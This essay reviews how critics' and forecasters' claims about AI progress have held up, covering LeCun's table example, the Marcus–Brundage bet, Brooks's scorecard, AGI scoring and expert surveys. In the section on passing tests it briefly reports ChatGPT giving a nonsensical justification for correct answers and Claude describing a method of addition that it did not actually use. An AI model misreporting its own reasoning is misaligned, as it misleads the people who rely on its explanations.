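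In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that models like GPT-4 will never manage "true planning" because their fixed design does not let them loop back or explore new possibilities on demand. He was right about what a network can do in a single pass, but reasoning models get around that limit with a chain of thought. A critic could still deny that this is *true* planning, because Newport named no task that would settle the question.

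### An object on a pushed table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more specific claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. He argued that text contains only a tiny part of what we need to know about the world. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object obviously moves too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this. He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT 5000".

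Chatbots could soon answer this question. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 could easily reason about such physical interactions a year later. LeCun's premise was also doubtful, since physics textbooks explain friction and novels often describe teacups carried on trays. His interview then put the answer on the internet, where later models could read it, so a correct reply to his exact question is now very weak evidence of physical reasoning.

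Changing the question would make a better test, because the object does not always move with the table. It starts to slide if the table's acceleration *a* is too high for friction to hold it, and an evenly weighted block tips over if it is too tall for its width:

slides if *a* > μ*g*; tips over if *a* > *g* × *w*/*h*

Here *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, μ is the coefficient of friction, and *w* and *h* are the block's width and height. If μ is 0.4, a book lying flat slides only above 3.9 metres per second squared, so at 3 it moves with the surface beneath it. A carton 7 cm wide and 28 cm tall tips over at about 2.5, so it falls at 3. A model that had only memorized LeCun's answer would get the book right and the carton wrong.

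LeCun's defenders can reply that his argument was about understanding the world, not typed answers. Just before the example, he told Fridman that he believed in "grounded intelligence", which learns how the world works from a rich source such as vision. Nearly an hour earlier, he had asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when a car can't after millions of hours of simulated practice. He had also said that the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat.

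LeCun has kept to these points. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes him using the cat example again in February 2024. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, from that March, he repeats the driving example and adds that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go. In a 2026 interview with the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he still hopes that machines will learn the structure of the world by predicting video, which has turned out to be much harder than predicting text. He therefore did not invent the driving example to defend his argument after chatbots got the earlier table example right.

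Still, LeCun was wrong to say that the model would never learn about the table. His broader thesis is harder to test. In a 2022 essay quoted in Marcus's *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning claim that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Many leading models now also train on images, so if one reached human level, LeCun could fairly say that it had not learned from language alone.

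Recent evidence supports a weaker version of his view. Some leading models still have trouble with questions like the one about the car wash, and people far outscore them on questions about images and video. Another of his claims has held up poorly. In May 2024 he told the Financial Times, in an interview excerpted by Slashdot, that language models could not reason "in any reasonable definition of the term". He was describing models that predate o1, but only a very narrow definition of reasoning would exclude the system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

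### Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus has done more than most critics to make his doubts testable. On 31 May 2022, he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet against Musk's claims about the future of AI (Marcus, 2022). Others joined in and raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not take the bet. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a bet that Marcus loses if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

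| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
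| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A panel that both men accept will judge the result. It can credit AI with a task nobody has tried if it thinks about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work would be enough. The rule deals with a common tracking problem, which is that companies have no reason to attempt tasks with no market. The bet leaves out physical tasks that Marcus had proposed earlier, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so in that respect he made the test easier for AI.

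Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, an ordinary gambler would need to be about 91% sure of winning to take the bet. Even if AI were certain to do the six easier tasks, it would also have to do at least two of the four hardest for Brundage to win. For that to be 91% likely, each of the four would need about a 69% chance, if they were independent. But each man has promised to donate his own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity, and the odds are a loose guide to what Brundage believed.

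In an early forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. For another question on the same page, forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements he had previously proposed would happen before 2030. They apparently expected him to win the bet that was harder for AI and had the earlier deadline, and to lose on the easier one. Either result would depend as much on where he had set the pass mark as on whether his view of AI was right.

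The bet runs for another 13 months. Of the four hardest tasks, proof conversion looks closest, given how much mathematics AI has already written in Lean. But to pass the agreed test, the AI must convert all 20 of 20 papers from different fields, and a system that succeeded on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time. The Riemann proof may be a discovery of the required quality, but the discovery task allows little or no human involvement, and Alpöge says he set the direction.

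Both men would accept eight successes as strong evidence of generality, but fewer than eight would be much weaker evidence against it. A reader noted in a comment on the announcement that few people can write a Pulitzer-level book or make a Nobel-level discovery, so Brundage could lose the bet even if a system matched most adults.

Marcus's general criticisms are harder to score. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, he told the New York Times that it was unreliable, made things up and did not understand the physical or psychological world. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to*, he maintains that scaling has not come close to solving these problems. Models do still make things up, but "unreliable" has no defined threshold, so a system that went from one fabrication per page to one per thousand pages would still fit the description.

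### Brooks's yearly scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist with 50 years in AI, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) defines "NET" as no earlier than a given year, "BY" as by that year, and "NIML" as not in his lifetime, which he takes to end no sooner than 2050. He never changes the original wording and marks each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

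He judges that his predictions held up well overall but were slightly too optimistic. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of already published work. Language models fit that prediction very well, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. He also expected a conversational agent with long-term context to be in use by 2025. He considers that prediction too optimistic, because language models retain nothing beyond their input text unless someone adds a separate memory.

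In a mid-year update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) called seven more predictions early and left 19 open. The open predictions include an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse (not before 2030) and a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog (not before 2048).

A "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right if progress is slow. Someone who knew nothing about robots could have written "not before 2028" beside every technology in 2018 and still have a good record in robotics. But such predictions can fail, and Brooks made his when many people expected driverless taxis everywhere within a few years. The approach is less informative about language models, since a list from 2018 could hardly mention them. His newer prediction, that their success by 2036 will depend on explaining their outputs and constraining them, includes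 no number.

Brooks also judges his own predictions, which matters most for a category he calls "hemming and hawing", where something he said would take longer seems to have arrived but is not what people had promised. For example, Waymo's taxis have no driver, but remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. Brooks wants credit for accuracy in such cases, which favors his own record, but he does not always insist on it. He had predicted that truly driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and he now counts Waymo's service toward that total. It ran in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so his prediction looks likely to hold even under the looser definition.

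### Where the claims stand

François Chollet and Andrej Karpathy have described what AI still lacks but have not made bets about it. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents still lacked continual learning, could not use a computer well and were not intelligent enough to do an employee's work.

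| Claimant and date | Claim | Pass mark and judge | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with a pushed table | None | Wrong as stated |
| LeCun, 2022 | Machines cannot learn to drive in about 20 hours, as teenagers do | A number of hours, but no judge | Open |
| Marcus, 2022 | ChatGPT is unreliable and does not understand the world | None | Marcus says it is still true |
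| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Brundage bets that AI will manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Eight tasks; an agreed panel | Open |
| Brooks, 2018 | The next big thing in AI will come between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks | Correct |
| Brooks, 2018 | An agent with long-term context will be in use by 2025 | Brooks | Too optimistic, by his own verdict |
| Chollet, 2024 | AGI is not here while people can still make tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI | Each new test | Systems have beaten three versions of ARC-AGI; claim open |
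| Karpathy, 2025 | Agents lack continual learning and cannot use computers well | None | Computer use much better; continual learning open |

The critics disagree on which obstacles matter. Karpathy and Demis Hassabis both list continual learning among the missing abilities. LeCun told Fridman in 2022 that it was not fundamental and would become easy or obsolete once machines could learn predictive models of the world. A breakthrough in continual learning would therefore remove a main objection for some critics but not for LeCun.

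Even a careful forecaster with a definite test can have trouble judging whether a prediction has failed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions its writer made that January, including one that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer, AI was proving dozens of obscure theorems, and the writer decided that this prediction had failed, but on closer inspection found the result more ambiguous. The writer's estimate of METR's time horizon needed much less interpretation, and by early March it was clearly too low.

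### Adding up the parts of intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) combines the obstacles into a single score rather than tracking them separately. It weights ten abilities at 10% each, and a well-educated adult would score 100%.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
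| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The 30-point rise took 29 months, and at that rate GPT-5's successors would gain the remaining 43 points by early 2029. That date is not a sound forecast for AGI, because ten of those points are for storing long-term memories. Both models scored zero there, so there is no upward trend to extrapolate. Models could reach 90% by perfecting everything else and still be unable to remember a colleague's name from one week to the next.

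The total also depends on the choice to weight all ten abilities equally. GPT-5 would score about 51% if memory storage counted for 20% and the other abilities shrank in proportion, and 63% if memory storage were left out. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give zero. That may better describe a system that retains nothing between sessions, but it would hide all the progress since GPT-4.

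A product can partly compensate for the missing memory by keeping notes or rereading a long history. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds mask the gap. As in the argument about Astra's harness on ARC-AGI-3, whether this matters depends on the purpose. An employer may not care how a system remembers, but a system that has to reread its notes before each customer call will be slow, and it may still not have learned how to handle a difficult customer.

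The forum essay *LLMs have made no progress on any of these problems* makes the more basic objection that a higher benchmark score need not mean a system is closer to general intelligence. The ten-part score partly answers this, because readers can see which parts have changed. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) goes further by comparing a system with people on each of ten cognitive faculties and reporting a profile rather than a sum. A profile has the advantage of not producing a headline such as "57% of the way to AGI".

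### What the surveys asked

Surveys are another way to judge how serious the obstacles are, but they measure opinion. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers whether scaling current approaches was likely to produce AGI. AI Impacts asks when machines will outperform people at every task, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks when machines will meet its standard for non-physical jobs.

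| Survey | Sample and date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 475 researchers, published March 2025 | 76% thought scaling current approaches unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 authors of AI papers, 2023 | Even odds by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Authors of AI papers, December 2024 | Even odds by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, April and May 2026 | Median year of 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

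The survey question gave no date, although people often quote the 76% figure against near-term forecasts. A random sample of 475 would have a margin of error of about four points, but researchers chose whether to respond. The ambiguity of "current approaches" is a bigger problem than this self-selection. A respondent may have meant larger models trained only to predict text, or may have included reinforcement learning and software that lets models use tools. If AGI came from some mixture of these, both the 76% and those who disagreed with them could claim to have been right.

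AI Impacts repeats the same question across its surveys, so the answers can show how opinion changes. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave even odds of AGI by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the results do not show whether researchers had learned something important about how far away AGI was or were just impressed by the chatbot. Either way, they could not have known the date very well if their estimate moved by 13 years in one year.

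The Forecasting Research Institute can already compare its panel's shorter-term forecasts with events. It says recent results suggest that the median expert has substantially underestimated progress on benchmarks. Such an underestimate may not be a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, because an expert who doubts that test skill carries over to other work could have predicted every score correctly and still forecast 2050.

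### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* was unusually easy to check because Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors attached numbers and months to their scenario. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that the quantities it tracked had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later grading put the figure at about 75%, meaning that a year of progress covered what the scenario had expected in nine months.

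The scenario was published in April 2025 and reaches its equivalent of powerful AI about 29 months later, in September 2027. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 45 months, until about the end of 2028. At 75%, it would happen in mid-2028. Either date would be a serious miss for anyone who planned around 2027, but the scenario would still have come much closer than most AI researchers would have guessed.

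This calculation assumes that the later predictions will be delayed in the same proportion as the early ones. The early predictions were mostly about benchmark scores, computing power and revenue. The later ones depend on AI taking over AI research, so the first year's grades are weak evidence about them. Progress could fall much further behind the forecast if research taste proves hard to automate, or catch up if AI speeds up AI research as the laboratories expect.

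The grades also apply to a single scenario, while its creators gave a range of dates for AGI. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario was published. In November 2025 he said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave a date of around 2030 with a lot of uncertainty. He and his colleagues moved their estimates earlier again in April 2026, after METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected. Changing a forecast when progress is slower or faster than expected is a reasonable response to the evidence, although people sometimes mock forecasters for it.

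### When a system passes and the doubt remains

The Winograd sentences show how a system can pass a test without the ability its designers cared about. In one example that Saraswat and Davis discuss, ChatGPT chose the right noun in both versions of the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, but it explained that the suitcase must be too small because the sentence does not mention its size. Davis points out that this is nonsense, because the sentence mentions the size of neither object. Anyone who saw only the two answers would have thought that the model understood the sentences.

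A bad explanation does not prove that the model guessed, since Claude could add two numbers correctly and then describe a method it had not used. More generally, a critic who dismisses every pass as a trick should explain what difference the missing ability makes. If its absence affects real work, it should also cause failures on some other test, which the critic should be able to name. Clarke's group did this for causal reasoning by showing how far a random forest could get on CLadder without any, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did it by deleting the nouns. Their doubts deserve more weight than a general suspicion because other people can repeat the experiments.

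### Moving the goalposts

The opposite complaint is that critics state a new obstacle each time a system overcomes the last one. Marcus gives his opponents some grounds for it, because to them he seems to keep the same conclusion while changing his examples. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he accepts that later versions of GPT have corrected many individual mistakes, but he still attributes the remaining ones to a lack of world models, as he had in 2019. In 2025 he found new support in Apple's puzzles. According to *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, the puzzles show that even reasoning models fail to reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem in their training.

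Marcus can reasonably reply that if new failures keep appearing after old ones are fixed, the underlying fault remains. Correcting GPT's answer to a particular word problem does not give it a model of the world. But if a system passed several rounds of new tests, the fault would probably be gone, and Marcus would need to say how many rounds would change his mind. Researchers can also check his diagnosis by examining the inside of the networks. Small networks trained on Othello moves and taxi routes have formed usable maps of their worlds, so a general claim that such systems cannot have world models is false. A better criticism is that many of these maps are incomplete or fail on unusual trips.

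How much a pass should count against an obstacle depends on how surprising it would be if the obstacle were real:

new odds = old odds × P(pass if the obstacle is real) / P(pass if it is not)

Suppose we start with even odds that some obstacle is real. If a system would pass a fresh, private test 20% of the time with the obstacle and 80% without it, three independent passes reduce the probability of the obstacle to about 1.5%. With old public tests that models may have trained on, the figures might be 70% and 90%, and three passes would reduce the probability only to 32%. So Marcus can be right to dismiss a pass on a familiar puzzle, but he would be wrong to dismiss a series of passes on new ones. If he thought a pass equally likely with or without the obstacle, neither passes nor failures would be evidence about it.

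Chollet's method has always included making a harder test after a system beats the last one. But it also requires him to keep finding tasks that ordinary people can do and AI cannot, so failing to find them would count against him. The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years and the third about six months, which suggests that such tasks are getting harder to find, at least among puzzles and simple games.

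Companies and their supporters also change their standards after the fact. Brooks notes that "flying car" used to mean a car that could both drive and fly, and now means an electric helicopter with no wheels. Jensen Huang could declare AGI achieved because his definition was so loose. Anthropic's earliest date for powerful AI has slipped by about a year. Forecasters should admit error when they miss a stated date, just as critics are expected to when a model passes their stated test.

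LeCun's dishwasher example would make a good test for both sides. A robot could watch one person clear a table and load a dishwasher, then try the same job in 20 homes it had never seen. LeCun and the robot's makers would agree beforehand on the judges, the number of broken plates allowed, and what each side would concede depending on the result.
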